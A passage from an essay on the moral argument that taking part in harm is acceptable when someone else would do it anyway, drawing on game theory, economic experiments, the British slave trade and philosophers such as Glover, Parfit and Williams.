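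Suppose two firms can sell tear gas to a police force, and either could supply all of it. The business is worth 2 (in millions, say) to a firm that has it alone, and 1 to each if they share it. The owners also dislike the injuries, and each would give up 3 to prevent them. The police use the same amount of gas whether one firm sells or both do, so the replacement rate is 1. Each cell gives the result for the first firm, then for the second:

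| | Second firm refuses | Second firm sells |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm refuses** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| **First firm sells** | −1, −3 | −2, −2 |

If the first firm expects the second to sell, it does better by selling too (−2 instead of −3), since the injuries will happen anyway and selling gets it half the profit. If it is sure that the second will refuse, it does better by refusing (0 instead of −1). The second firm is in the same position. So the firms can settle into both refusing or both selling, and both would prefer that they both refuse. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

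When both firms sell gas to the police, each can truthfully say that the other would have supplied it. Premise 1 of the replacement argument is true for each firm separately, but the police have the gas only because both firms believe that premise.

With these numbers, a firm does better by refusing if it thinks the other firm is more than 50 percent likely to refuse. As the number of firms grows, it gets harder to believe that all the others will refuse, and a single seller is enough to supply the police. If seven other firms each independently have a 90 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all seven refuse is only 48 percent.

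Now suppose the business is worth 4 instead of 2, and nothing else changes:

| | Second firm refuses | Second firm sells |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm refuses** | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| **First firm sells** | 1, −3 | −1, −1 |

The firms are now in a prisoner's dilemma. Selling is better for each firm whatever the other does, but both would still prefer neither selling (0 each) to both selling (−1 each). A promise from the second firm not to sell no longer helps, because the first firm could then have the whole market to itself.

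Firms in both situations can defend themselves by saying that someone else would sell the gas. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the firm would stop if it knew that all the others would. A firm in the assurance game would. A firm in the prisoner's dilemma would carry on, so its competitors' behaviour isn't its real reason for selling. (If the business were worth more than 6, half of it would outweigh the owners' concern about the injuries, and neither firm would even wish that both had refused.)

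### Eight people and eight mice

In Bonn, Falk and colleagues tested how 252 people, mainly students, behave in such a situation. Each could take €10 and have a healthy young mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live for about two years. Participants first watched a video of the killing. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46 percent took the money.

The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the rest of the group had chosen. Anyone who took the money received €10, but if even one person took it, all eight of the group's mice died. In this version 58.6 percent took the money. At least one person did so in every group, and all the mice died. (They were surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have gassed, which the participants learned only afterwards.)

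Participants were more likely to take the money if they thought their refusal was unlikely to matter. But participants overestimated their influence. Half put the chance that all seven others would refuse at 10 percent or more, but with only 41.4 percent refusing, the chance was about 0.2 percent. More accurate beliefs would probably have led even more participants to take the money.

Their answers also show roughly how much they valued the mice. Someone who sees a 25 percent chance that refusing will save all eight, and takes the €10 anyway, can't value them at more than €40. From such comparisons, Falk and colleagues estimated that about 14 percent of participants would refuse whatever they expected the others to do, and that only 8.9 percent would kill eight mice for €10 if the decision were theirs alone. The remaining three quarters or so, like the firms in the assurance game, would refuse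 if they could be sure the others would too.

Reliable promises to refuse the money would not have saved all the mice, however. If 8.9 percent of people would take the money in any case, a random group of eight has a 47 percent chance of containing no such person. Promises could therefore have saved the mice in about half of the groups. In the rest, at least one member would have taken the money anyway, and the mice would have died. This calculation relies on a statistical model of how much people care about mice, and nobody has tested it by letting the groups make promises.

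A second experiment, with 481 participants, replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. People who decided alone could keep €10 or have €15 donated, and 39.7 percent kept the money. In groups of eight, the charity received €120 only if everyone gave up their €10. Of the people in groups, 58.3 percent kept the money, and no group made the donation. The researchers then ran an unannounced second round. Selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups, whose members had just learned that their donation had failed, and by less than one point among people deciding alone.

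In another 30 groups, people chose one at a time and could see the earlier choices. In the first round, about a third of those who found the donation intact took the money. Once someone had taken it, 95 percent of those who chose later did too. Of the people who chose first, 43 percent took the money in the first round and 77 percent in the second. Two of the 30 groups saved the donation.

These participants could have been exaggerating other people's selfishness to excuse their own. To check, the team asked 87 observers with no stake in the outcome to predict what groups deciding simultaneously would do. The observers' estimates were about the same as the participants', so most participants seem to have believed their own estimates.

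### Markets in which anyone can step in

A group in which one person can destroy everything is an extreme case. The vaccine-donation market that Ziegler and colleagues studied, described earlier, is closer to ordinary trade. Five buyers and five sellers made offers to each other, and every sale cancelled a €1.50 donation, enough for four doses of measles vaccine. The first sale in each round gave the buyer and seller €3.80 to divide between them. The gains then shrank to €0.20 for the last sales.

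The researchers varied how much each person could trade. When each person could trade only one unit, 16 percent tried to make the least profitable trades, compared with 83 percent when anyone could serve the whole market. In a third version, the market was as large as the unrestricted one, but nobody could trade more than three units, so a seller who held back still reduced the total, and 32 percent tried to make the least profitable trades. Before the market opened, participants deciding alone had wanted an average of €1.42 to cancel one donation.

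The 83 percent figure is far too high to reflect only a few unscrupulous traders, although someone who doesn't care about vaccines can keep selling after everyone else has stopped. The team also set up markets containing only people with middling scruples, and told them that the others were like them. Traders in these markets cancelled donations just as readily.

Another test changed what traders expected. Some groups saw figures from an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 traders had tried to make a particular low-profit sale, and others saw figures from a session in which none had. Traders who expected more competitors because of these figures were more likely to trade themselves. Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as a "self-fulfilling cycle", in which people with scruples act selfishly because they expect others to, and so confirm the others' expectations.

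### Does a clear norm weaken the excuse?

If people use the excuse only when they are unsure whether an act is wrong, a clear moral rule might stop them from using it. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) reported that participants did not use the excuse when a social norm classified the selfish act as immoral, but that without such a norm they were more inclined to act selfishly if another participant could take their place. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) concluded only that the data were "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse.

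The vaccine traders are hard to reconcile with this account. Their norm was clear, since 841 of 1,022 survey participants rated taking €1 instead of donating €1.50 as socially inappropriate. When anyone could replace them, they still disapproved of the trade but made it.

In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) found a third pattern, in which the excuse changed people's idea of what was acceptable. They gave 2,369 Germans three purchasing choices, such as one between an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train journey. Some participants also read that the flight would take place anyway and that someone else might take their seat. This raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points. The share choosing a cheap T-shirt over an organic one rose by 5.4 points, though the evidence is weaker, and there was no clear effect on apples from New Zealand. People who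 read the excuse thought more of the others would fly, and rated the ordinary T-shirt and the imported apples as more acceptable.

Nobody actually flew to Paris, but for a randomly chosen fifth of participants, one purchase had real consequences. The cheaper option paid them the difference in price, and the greener one led to a donation that reduced carbon emissions. No other participant could undo that donation, so the excuse didn't apply to these consequences, but it still influenced people. A contradictory excuse, that their seat might stay empty if they didn't fly, had an even larger effect, raising the share who chose the flight by 12.1 points. Participants seem to have welcomed any reason to feel less responsible, whether or not it was a good one.

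These findings are partly compatible, because the norms differed in strength. On a scale from −2 to 2, the German participants gave flying an average rating of −0.12, close to neutral. An excuse can easily shift such a weakly held opinion, and Bartling and Özdemir also found that the excuse works where no norm exists.

Their study is harder to reconcile with the vaccine market, where the norm was clear and people ignored it. One plausible explanation is that the vaccine traders could watch each other break the norm, sale after sale. They still believed that people ought not to trade, but no longer expected anyone to hold back. The charity experiment supports this explanation, since almost everybody gave up on the donation once one person had visibly destroyed it. If this is right, a norm protects against the excuse only while people expect others to follow it.

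Correcting people's expectations may not be enough to undo the effect of the excuses. *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026) reports a follow-up to the German survey, which found that the effect could last and that telling participants how others had really chosen did not reliably cancel it.

Researchers also dispute whether markets themselves make people less moral. In 2013 Armin Falk and Nora Szech reported that 46 percent of people deciding alone would kill a mouse for €10, compared with 72 percent of sellers who bargained with a buyer. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020), Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir objected that the people deciding alone had chosen once, while the sellers had bargained ten times and counted as willing if they accepted €10 or less in any round.

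Their own experiment offered people up to 20 Swiss francs to cancel a donation for a leprosy patient's operation. With one round each, 41.2 percent of those deciding alone and 41.8 percent of those in a market accepted 10 francs or less. With ten rounds each, the figures rose to 69.4 and 74.5 percent, which do not differ significantly, so repetition had caused the earlier gap.

This criticism doesn't affect the later experiment with groups of eight, in which everyone decided once. The mechanism is also different. In a market of one buyer and one seller, either can save the mouse by refusing, so neither can say that someone else would have made the deal.

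### The slave trade, 1792 and after

Governments can get caught in the same cycle. On 2 April 1792, William Wilberforce asked the House of Commons to abolish the British slave trade. Opponents answered that France, Spain, Portugal and other nations would take over whatever trade Britain gave up, so Africans would gain nothing and Britain would lose the business. They could also claim that foreign ships would be worse, because a 1788 law had limited how many captives a British ship could carry.

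William Pitt, the prime minister, replied that the slave trade would never end if every nation waited for all the others. Other countries could make the same argument with more justice, he said, by asking why they should give up the trade when Britain, which was more deeply involved than any of them, had refused to. If Britain used their guilt to excuse its own, it would also become answerable for their crimes.

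Pitt noticed that opponents of abolition were treating other countries' behaviour as fixed when it depended partly on Britain's. The Commons voted by 230 to 85 for *gradual* abolition, but the House of Lords did not agree, and British ships carried hundreds of thousands more people before Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807.

Opponents of British abolition were right that other carriers would expand. According to the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade Database, which combines shipping records with estimates for missing voyages, British ships took about 750,000 of the two million people carried from Africa between 1776 and 1800, and practically none between 1826 and 1850. Between those two periods, the number carried on Portuguese and Brazilian ships rose from about 670,000 to 1.3 million, and on Spanish ships from a few thousand to 400,000. All the non-British carriers together took some 510,000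 more people than in the earlier period, which is about 68 percent of the number Britain had carried.

That figure is not the earlier formula's replacement rate, because too much else had changed. Revolution in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had destroyed the largest French market, and the United States had banned the import of slaves from 1808. Meanwhile, expanding coffee and sugar plantations in Brazil and Cuba were buying more people, and might have done so even if Britain had stayed in the trade. British abolition also closed Jamaica and the other British colonies to new captives, which removed buyers as well as ships, so the later ships mostly served different plantations.

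Pitt was too hopeful about the force of example. Denmark had decided on abolition two weeks before he spoke, and the American ban followed a timetable in the US constitution. Spain agreed to end its trade only in 1817, in return for £400,000 from Britain, and its merchants then carried on illegally. Brazil suppressed the traffic around 1850, after British warships had seized slave ships in its harbours. Money and force achieved more than example, but Britain could hardly have used either to make others stop while it was still the largest trader.

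### Ways out of the cycle

Firms in an assurance game need a reason to trust each other, and a conditional pledge can give them one. Each firm promises to stop selling if all the others make the same promise. Signing puts a firm at no disadvantage, because it can go on selling if its rivals refuse to sign. People in markets seem to want such arrangements. Ziegler and colleagues cite an experiment by Riehm and others in which traders preferred to make their own decision depend on whether others entered the market, and often punished immoral trading when given the chance.

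In the prisoner's dilemma, either firm can gain 1 by secretly breaking a pledge that both have signed. The agreement therefore needs inspectors who would notice and a penalty greater than 1.

The pledge also has to cover every firm that could serve the whole market. If one such firm refuses to sign, the pledge doesn't take effect, just as one person was enough to kill eight mice. A lower threshold can work where the firms that don't sign could replace only part of the output. For example, coal companies' borrowing fell even though many banks never restricted their lending.

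A promise to stop if rivals also stop is easy to abuse. A firm that is certain one rival will never agree can make the promise without risking having to stop. A conditional promise, such as those some AI developers have made, is more convincing if it specifies who must stop and how anyone would check, and if the firm is working to persuade its rivals to agree.

Treaties are conditional pledges between states, and they have the same weakness when a party can gain by cheating. Under Britain's 1817 treaties with Spain and Portugal, Britain and each partner could search each other's ships for captives, and courts with judges from both countries ruled on any ship seized. But at first a navy could seize only a ship with captives on board, so slave traders could wait off the African coast with an empty hold and load when no warship was near. In 1835 Spain agreed to let the navies seize ships that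 were merely fitted out for the trade.

Within a single country, the government can change the payoffs by fining each firm that sells tear gas. In the second table, a fine of more than 1 makes selling alone worse than both refusing, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Both firms could still end up selling, because each would rather pay the fine and share the profit than refuse while the other sells. A fine of more than 2 makes refusing the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does.

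Such rules need voters' support, and people may be less willing to give it when they are replaceable. Holzmann set up a market in which participants could buy up to two products that caused carbon emissions. In one version a single buyer decided how much to purchase, and in the other a second buyer could take whatever the first had left. Total purchases were higher with two buyers. The first buyers seem to have bought little more because they were replaceable, and most of the increase came from second buyers taking what the first had left. Participants then voted on whether to put a price on the emissions. Support was about five percentage points lower in the market with two buyers, but only when the revenue went into the state budget. When it went back to the participants or to environmental projects, being replaceable made no significant difference.

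## Can it be wrong to take part if taking part changes nothing?

Suppose the tear-gas firm from the earlier examples, whose canisters injure 100 people a year, can prove that if it refused to sell to the police, a rival would supply just as many identical canisters at the same price, starting the same day. Hardly any real seller could prove this, but the example settles the factual premise, so only the moral premise is left to argue about. That premise is that taking part in a harmful activity is acceptable whenever refusing would not help the victims.

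In a 1975 paper that later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), Jonathan Glover thought the "someone else will do it" excuse very hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. His main example is a scientist who thinks his country should not develop chemical weapons but takes a job developing them, because someone else would take it if he didn't. Glover held this view while recognising that the excuse also seems to cover working as a hired killer or as a torturer for the South African police, since somebody will always be willing to do those jobs.

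### Small differences and no difference

People often say that an act makes no difference when it makes a tiny one. Glover contrasts voting with using electricity. If one candidate has 1,000 votes, the other loses with 999 and wins with 1,001, and a vote that doesn't take a candidate past that threshold has no effect on who wins. But someone who switches on a heater during a power shortage may prolong everyone's power cut by a hundredth of a second. Nobody notices the extra time, but each further heater adds a little more.

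To show that such harms count, Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village, each taking one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they have scruples, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No bandit noticeably harms anyone, because no villager can notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover's principle of divisibility holds that when many acts together cause a noticeable harm, each causes a fraction of it, so each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total.

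Some philosophers doubt that tiny harms can simply be added up. In a similar example from Derek Parfit, each of many torturers turns a dial by an amount that no victim can feel. An article in the New Statesman quotes the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who calls Parfit's treatment of it "not uncontentious", and asks whether it is really no worse to cause one person excruciating pain than to make an undetectable change to a thousand people. Still, anyone who excuses each bandit has to explain who is responsible for the stolen lunches.

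The principle matters for small sellers in large markets. Even the smallest oil producer is responsible for its whole share of the extra oil that people burn, though no driver notices its effect on the price. But the principle gives no argument against the tear-gas firm. Suppose a 101st bandit will take any bean that another leaves behind. A bandit who holds back then saves the villagers nothing, so there is no harm to divide.

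### What if everyone did it?

A popular reply to the scientist is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thinks this question doesn't help once we describe the act fully. The scientist is taking a weapons job that an equally qualified colleague would take if he refused. If everyone in exactly that position accepted, the country would end up with the same weapons as if they had all refused and colleagues had taken the jobs.

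If we leave the colleague out of the description, the test can give dangerous advice. A country that asked only what would happen if all countries disarmed might disarm alone, and its enemies might destroy it. A tear-gas firm in the assurance game that applied the same test might be the only one to refuse, which is the worst result for the firm and leaves the police with just as much gas.

Lyons also objects on grounds of fairness. If six people can push a car uphill and eight offer to help, it seems unfair for two of them to stand and watch. Glover answers that each person who stands aside makes the work harder for the others, whereas somebody who stays at home on election day doesn't make voting any harder. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, points out that people who care about fairness may think free-riding is wrong even when it burdens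 nobody.

The fairness objection is weak against the tear-gas firm in either case, because its rival is not making a sacrifice that the firm could exploit. If its rivals refused to sell, the firm would be taking advantage of their restraint, but then nobody would replace it, so it could no longer use the replacement argument.

### Side effects and spirals

Glover himself replies that the scientist's claim about his replacement covers only the weapons work. Taking the job has other effects, and these often count against it.

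One concerns what the scientist would otherwise do. If he refuses, he can look for research that does some good. The other applicants probably care less about usefulness, so whatever they do if he takes the job is less likely to be valuable. (This is an early version of the chain of replacements that Benjamin Todd later described.)

The scientist's choice also influences his colleagues. Anyone who takes the job makes weapons research a little more respectable. If the scientist refuses it on principle, he makes the work slightly less respectable and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite, whereas an applicant who wanted the job and didn't get it may just complain about the shortage of jobs.

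He might instead take the job and work as slowly as he can without getting fired, so that the research progresses more slowly than it would under his replacement. Glover warns that this requires constant deception, which may spread to the rest of the man's life. A person who regularly disgusts himself may also find it harder to behave morally in other ways.

The most important side effects are what Glover calls "spirals", in which the number of people who do something can influence others, whose behaviour influences others in turn. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. A small party that gains votes looks more likely to win, which attracts more votes. Spirals can be strong, as in the charity experiment described earlier, where one selfish choice set off nearly all the later ones.

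A refusal can start a spiral in the other direction, though usually nobody can predict where one will begin or how fast it will grow. Glover thinks consequentialists should take account of spirals wherever they may occur, and that the principle of divisibility applies to them. Under that principle, one vote out of eight million is too small to notice in the total but still contributes its share to whatever the total brings about.

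These side effects are not always large enough to make taking part wrong. Glover imagines a scientist considering a weapons job who has little influence on his colleagues, a large family to feed and almost no chance of other work. If the side effects are slight, Glover accepts that the scientist may take the job. He prefers this conclusion to a long list of absolute prohibitions, or to the rule he takes from Solzhenitsyn, that lies may come into the world but not through me. He suspects that we resist the conclusion partly because we admire people who refuse, and confuse judging a person's character with judging what he ought to do.

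Glover ends by saying that people who accept the argument in a particular case should sometimes keep quiet about it. He thinks others would misuse it, because most people don't weigh consequences carefully and tend to favour themselves. If he is right, ministers in particular should not rely on the argument, since they use it in public to defend whole industries.

### Two gunmen

Parfit agreed with much of this reasoning. In *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), he imagines 100 miners trapped by rising water. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save the miners, and five are available. One of the five could save ten other people on his own. If he joins the rescue instead, those ten die and no additional miners are saved, because the other four would have saved all 100 without him. Crediting him with a fifth of the rescue, or 20 lives, would wrongly make joining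 look better than saving the ten. Parfit concludes that we benefit or harm people only if they end up better or worse off than if we had acted differently.

This conclusion supports the tear-gas firm, but Parfit saw that it was incomplete. Suppose X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither has made the man worse off, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit therefore proposed that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

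Parfit then had to say whose acts belong to the set. In one of his cases, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it, and that Y does not join X in harming the man, because the man would not have been harmed if X alone had acted differently. So Parfit counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without the word "smallest", he notes, the group could include people who had nothing to do with the harm.

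This rule probably does not condemn the tear-gas firm. The police could have prevented every injury by not using the gas, so the smallest group consists of the police alone. Also, the second gunman has fired, whereas the rival has only been willing to sell, so there is no second act for the firm's sale to combine with. Parfit's argument fits better where two firms have both delivered more gas than the police need, and each defends itself by citing the other's stock.

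Parfit also suggests, more directly to the point, that someone may do the best he can, given what others do, and still fail to do what he ought. If his group could do better, and he could persuade it to, he should try. On this view, a firm that sells tear gas only because its rival otherwise would is at fault if it never asked the rival whether both might stop.

Parfit later withdrew his main claim. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. He argued that consequentialists should judge each act separately. They can still condemn the two gunmen, since neither could be sure that the other would shoot straight, and each took a serious risk that his own shot would make the difference. They can also tell the firm to call its rival, because the call may have good effects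 of its own.

Other philosophers continued to defend the claim Parfit had abandoned. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if merely participating has no moral importance in itself. But the gunmen are a weak basis for condemning a supplier who knows he is replaceable, because much of the case against them depends on the uncertainty, which is absent from the example of the tear-gas firm.

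### Jim and the jellybeans

The philosopher Bernard Williams invented a case that also involves no uncertainty. Jim, a traveller, arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. If he shoots one himself, the other nineteen will be released. If he declines, all twenty will die. Williams used the case to argue that consequentialists leave too little room for a person's integrity, but he didn't say that Jim should decline.

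Many non-consequentialists think Jim may shoot. Christensen argues that their reason can't be only the number of lives saved. If the soldiers offered to free everyone in return for Jim killing a person from the next village, whom the soldiers had no plans to harm, many of the same people would forbid it. Evidently it matters to them that the man Jim shoots would have died anyway. So even people who reject consequentialism sometimes accept part of the replacement argument.

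Victor Tadros changed the case to show the limits of that concession. In his variant, the soldier plans to kill only one villager. If Jim kills the villager instead, the soldier will give Jim some jellybeans that would otherwise go to waste. This leaves the villager no worse off than if Jim declined, but Tadros says "it is surely wrong for Jim to kill".

| Case | Would the victim die anyway? | Result of Jim's killing him | Usual non-consequentialist verdict |
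|---|---|---|---|
| Williams's original | Yes | 19 captives live | Many allow it |
| Victim from the next village | No | 20 captives live | Many forbid it |
| Tadros's variant | Yes | Jim gets jellybeans | Wrong |

If these verdicts are right, it matters that the victim would die anyway, but this isn't enough to justify killing him. Jim also needs a good reason, and a small personal profit is not one. The captives' point of view helps to explain why. Before Jim chooses whom to shoot, all twenty have reason to want him to accept, because his accepting would cut each one's chance of dying from certainty to one in twenty. The villager in Tadros's variant has no reason to want this.

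The lesser-harm version of the replacement argument resembles Williams's original case, since the participant claims to protect people who would otherwise suffer. When the motive is profit, the no-difference version looks more like Tadros's variant. A seller who uses the profits for a good cause is somewhere in between. Most people would judge Jim differently if the soldier offered medicine for a hundred sick children instead of jellybeans.

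A strict consequentialist must say that Jim should shoot the villager if there are no bad side effects, because somebody then gets to enjoy the jellybeans. Glover's distinction between acts and characters may make this less shocking. Anyone who would kill for sweets has an appalling character, and perhaps we are condemning that character rather than the act. People who think the act itself is wrong must reject premise 4, at least as a general rule.

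Christensen thinks this Jim obviously differs from many arms exporters. Jim has to kill the villager to get the jellybeans, so he intends the death. An exporter may merely foresee that the buyer will hurt people. If rebels destroyed the weapons just after delivery, the exporter's plan would still have succeeded, because it would have been paid.

This reply works better for a single sale than for a long business relationship. Tear gas is a consumable, so a firm that hopes for another order next year needs the police to use up this year's supply. Lack of intention also doesn't make harm acceptable by itself. People who distinguish intended from unintended harm usually add that the benefit must be large enough to justify the harm. The profit on 1,000 canisters is unlikely to justify the 100 injuries if they count in full, but almost any profit would be enough if they count for nothing because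 they would have happened anyway. So we still have to decide whether harm the seller can't prevent counts.

We can also change Tadros's case so that Jim doesn't intend the death. Suppose he sells the soldier the bullet for the jellybeans, and another trader is offering an identical bullet. Jim keeps the jellybeans even if the soldier misses. Selling the bullet seems less bad than firing it, but Jim is still profiting from a killing he knows is about to happen.

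Christensen sketches what is wrong with such profits. Victims of an oppressive state are at a double disadvantage, because the state can abuse them and several sellers are willing to help it. A seller who relies on the replacement argument uses both facts to make money. Funeral directors also earn a living from other people's misfortune, but they relieve some of the distress, while the arms seller profits by making the abuse possible. Christensen calls this exploitative and disrespectful, but he doesn't develop the idea, because he wants an objection that consequentialists can accept too.

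### Who counts as an accomplice?

Another objection to the replaceable seller is that it shares responsibility for what the police do with the gas. Philosophers call this complicity, and they disagree about whether someone must affect the outcome to be complicit.

Christopher Kutz thinks it can, because people become accountable for a wrong by intentionally taking part in a shared project, whether or not the project needed them. Budolfson quotes Kutz's slogan, "no participation without implication", in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*. Kutz's view explains why we would blame a bank robber's lookout even if nobody came by and a dozen friends had offered to keep watch instead.

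A tear-gas firm that trains the police and advises them on how to break up a demonstration is clearly a participant, so it is responsible for the injuries even if many rivals could have given the same advice. But a firm that sells to anyone with money, and doesn't care how the gas is used, may share no aim with the police. If complicity requires a shared aim, the firm's indifference could make it less complicit, which seems wrong. If complicity requires only knowingly supplying something useful, the firm is complicit, but so are many others, such as the company that sells the police their boots.

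The legal philosopher John Gardner denied that anyone can be an accomplice without making a causal difference. He thought a wrong couldn't come into the world through someone who had no effect on it. In his account, the person who commits a wrong and the accomplice both change what happens, the accomplice by affecting what the other person does.

Whether the replaceable firm is an accomplice depends on what "causal difference" means. If it means a difference to the final outcome, the firm is not an accomplice, because the police would have fired 1,000 canisters anyway. But in another sense the firm did help to cause the injuries, because the gas in the demonstrators' eyes came from its factory while the rival's canisters stayed in a warehouse. We normally say that a man who shoots someone dead caused the death, even if a second gunman was waiting to do the same. Requiring a causal link therefore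 doesn't automatically excuse people who are replaceable.

In a passage that Budolfson quotes, Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin say the word "complicity" is "morally pretty uninformative" and distinguish collaborating in a wrong from condoning it, and conspiring from turning a blind eye. They think the degree of responsibility depends on factors such as how central the contribution was and how much the contributor knew.

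On this approach, being replaceable can reduce a supplier's responsibility without removing it. The maker of the F-35's ejection seat is more central to what the aircraft does than one of many tear-gas firms is to what the police do, but the tear-gas firm may know more about how its product will hurt people. Hong Kong police had fired British tear gas at demonstrators only ten months before the British government issued its open licence for Hong Kong in July 2015, so officials could hardly claim not to know how the gas might be used. These factors are hard to combine because there is no rule for how much knowledge makes up for a less central role, and a seller will usually stress the factor that favours it.

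Mark Budolfson argues against the idea that any link to wrongdoing makes an act wrong. He discusses mainly consumers, and assumes for the sake of argument that one person's purchases have no effect on how much harm producers do. Someone might still say that buying factory-farmed meat makes a shopper complicit in cruelty. Budolfson replies that if such links were enough, we could hardly buy anything, because almost everything in a shop depends on transport that runs on oil, and oil companies routinely violate people's rights.

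Budolfson proposes that the strength of our reason to refrain from an act depends on how essential harm is to it. If the act is only loosely connected to wrongdoing, the reason is weak and our own interests can easily outweigh it. The reason is much stronger if the act could not be done without harm or a violation of rights. He argues that both the law and common sense already recognise such a distinction.

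The trade in execution drugs shows how this might apply to suppliers. A company that sells thiopental for executions is supplying a killing, so death is essential to the sale in a way that it isn't when a company sells the same drug to a hospital. This difference remains even if another company might be ready to provide the drug in both cases. On Budolfson's proposal, Dream Pharma could not excuse its sales to American prisons by pointing out that the prisons had other suppliers.

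Tear gas is harder to classify. Police forces sometimes buy it and never use it, so harm isn't essential to selling tear gas in general. Harm is much closer to essential if the buyer is ordering more because it has just used up its stock on peaceful demonstrators. As with Glover's scientist, the answer depends heavily on how fully we describe the act, although a fuller description makes the seller look worse and made the scientist look better in Lyons's test.

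### Contempt for the victims

Christensen's main objection is that the firm does make a difference, because selling weapons to an oppressive state can insult the people that state oppresses. He calls this "expressed harm", and his argument does not rely on complicity. This harm depends on the attitude that victims reasonably see in an act, and it occurs only if they know about the act and feel insulted. A consequentialist can therefore count it like any other reduction in welfare.

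The seller need not have the attitude. Christensen gives the example of Carol, who declines a birthday invitation from Fay because she will be on holiday. Two friends from Carol's church have just been suspended from work for homophobic remarks to Fay, who takes the refusal as another snub. Carol means no harm, but Fay's interpretation is reasonable and it hurts her. Similarly, an arms exporter may sell only when it expects to make no difference. The victims can't see that condition, only a foreign company arming their abusers, so they conclude that it would sell whatever the consequences.

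Rivals don't replace this harm the way they replace sales. Only one firm can fill a particular order, so one firm's sale replaces another's. But several firms can offer to fill it, and each offer may be a separate insult. Every two years London hosts an arms fair, Defence and Security Equipment International, to which the British government has invited Bahrain, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. If the United States invites the same governments, that doesn't cancel Britain's invitation. If rivals would replace all of a firm's sales, the replacement rate is 1 for the injuries but 0 for the insult of the firm's offer.

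A seller could try to show that it meant no contempt. Christensen suggests that Britain could have given a large share of its tear-gas profits to Hong Kong's democracy movement, which would have moved money from the police to their opponents. Announcing good intentions would not be enough. Britain's refusal of other licences would not prove much either, since it might have refused them to protect its own security or please an ally.

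The objection works best in cases like Hong Kong's, where demonstrators picked up canisters and could find out which country they came from. It works poorly when victims can't identify the seller, as when a farmer loses a crop to drought and has no idea which oil company's barrels contributed to it. A company can also avoid expressed harm by selling in secret. Christensen replies that we have other good reasons to demand openness, such as preventing corruption. That is a good argument against secrecy, but expressed harm still can't explain why most people would think a secret sale of tear gas at least as bad as a public one.

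Expressed harm may also be small compared with the benefits a seller can cite. To keep his argument simple, Christensen assumes that the sales bring no benefits that wouldn't exist without them. A minister who believes that arms exports support 100,000 jobs could accept everything Christensen says about insults and still approve the sale. But the central claim of the no-difference version, taken on its own, is false if the sale adds even a small harm.

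### How much blame people take off

People who aren't philosophers seem to treat replaceability as a partial excuse. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) asked 100 participants in each of three experiments to judge responsibility for something several contributors had achieved together. Half the participants read about a village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. The ship always succeeded and all three did their jobs equally well, but the number of other villagers who could have stepped in varied.

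Wu and Gerstenberg predicted that people would imagine the carpenter saying no and ask how likely the village was to find another. If there are *n* other carpenters and each would have agreed with probability *p*, then

replaceability = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With one other carpenter who agrees half the time, the figure is 0.5. With two it is 0.75, and with three 0.875, so each additional one adds less. Participants' ratings of responsibility followed the same pattern, dropping most between having no replacement and having one.

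In the second experiment, some of the possible replacements were busy and so less likely to help. On average, participants rated a carpenter's responsibility at 69.5 out of 100 when four colleagues were busy and 63.3 when four were readily available. They were therefore considering whether someone would have stepped in, as well as how many possible replacements there were.

The ratings never came close to zero. In the statistical model for the first experiment, a worker nobody could replace gets about 88 out of 100, and one who would certainly be replaced gets about 60. In the second experiment, the corresponding figures are 77 and 64. A substantial minority of people ignored replacements. A model in which only the actual contribution matters best fit the ratings of 18 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople in the first experiment, and 17 of the 50 in the second.

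These judgments may not be moral ones. The other half of the participants rated gears in a machine instead of people, and also assigned less responsibility to a gear with spares available. People don't blame gears, so participants may have been judging only how much each person or gear contributed to the result. *Corrigendum to 'If not me, then who?'* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2025) corrects the original claim that participants were assigned to people or gears at random. The lack of random assignment weakens comparisons between the two groups, but not the main finding, since each participant rated contributors with different numbers of replacements.

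Wu and Gerstenberg tested only good outcomes, but expected their model to apply to blame as well. Some evidence supports this. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, participants judged two people whose successive actions led to a death. The more likely they thought the victim was to have died without the first person, the less they blamed him. Their blame for the second person showed no such link. If this pattern holds generally, the excuse would reduce blame more for a supplier than for the police officer who fires the gas. But the analysis was exploratory, and participants who already thought the first man less guilty may have been more willing to believe that he made no difference.

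Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu found in *Responsibility for influencing others* (2026) that people hold someone more responsible if that person can affect what other members of a group do, and more responsible still if the person knows it. Glover had similarly argued that if someone as famous as Bertrand Russell refused to join in what everyone else was doing, it could matter enormously, even if a replacement took over his part of the work the next day.

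## Is refusing only a way of keeping one's hands clean?

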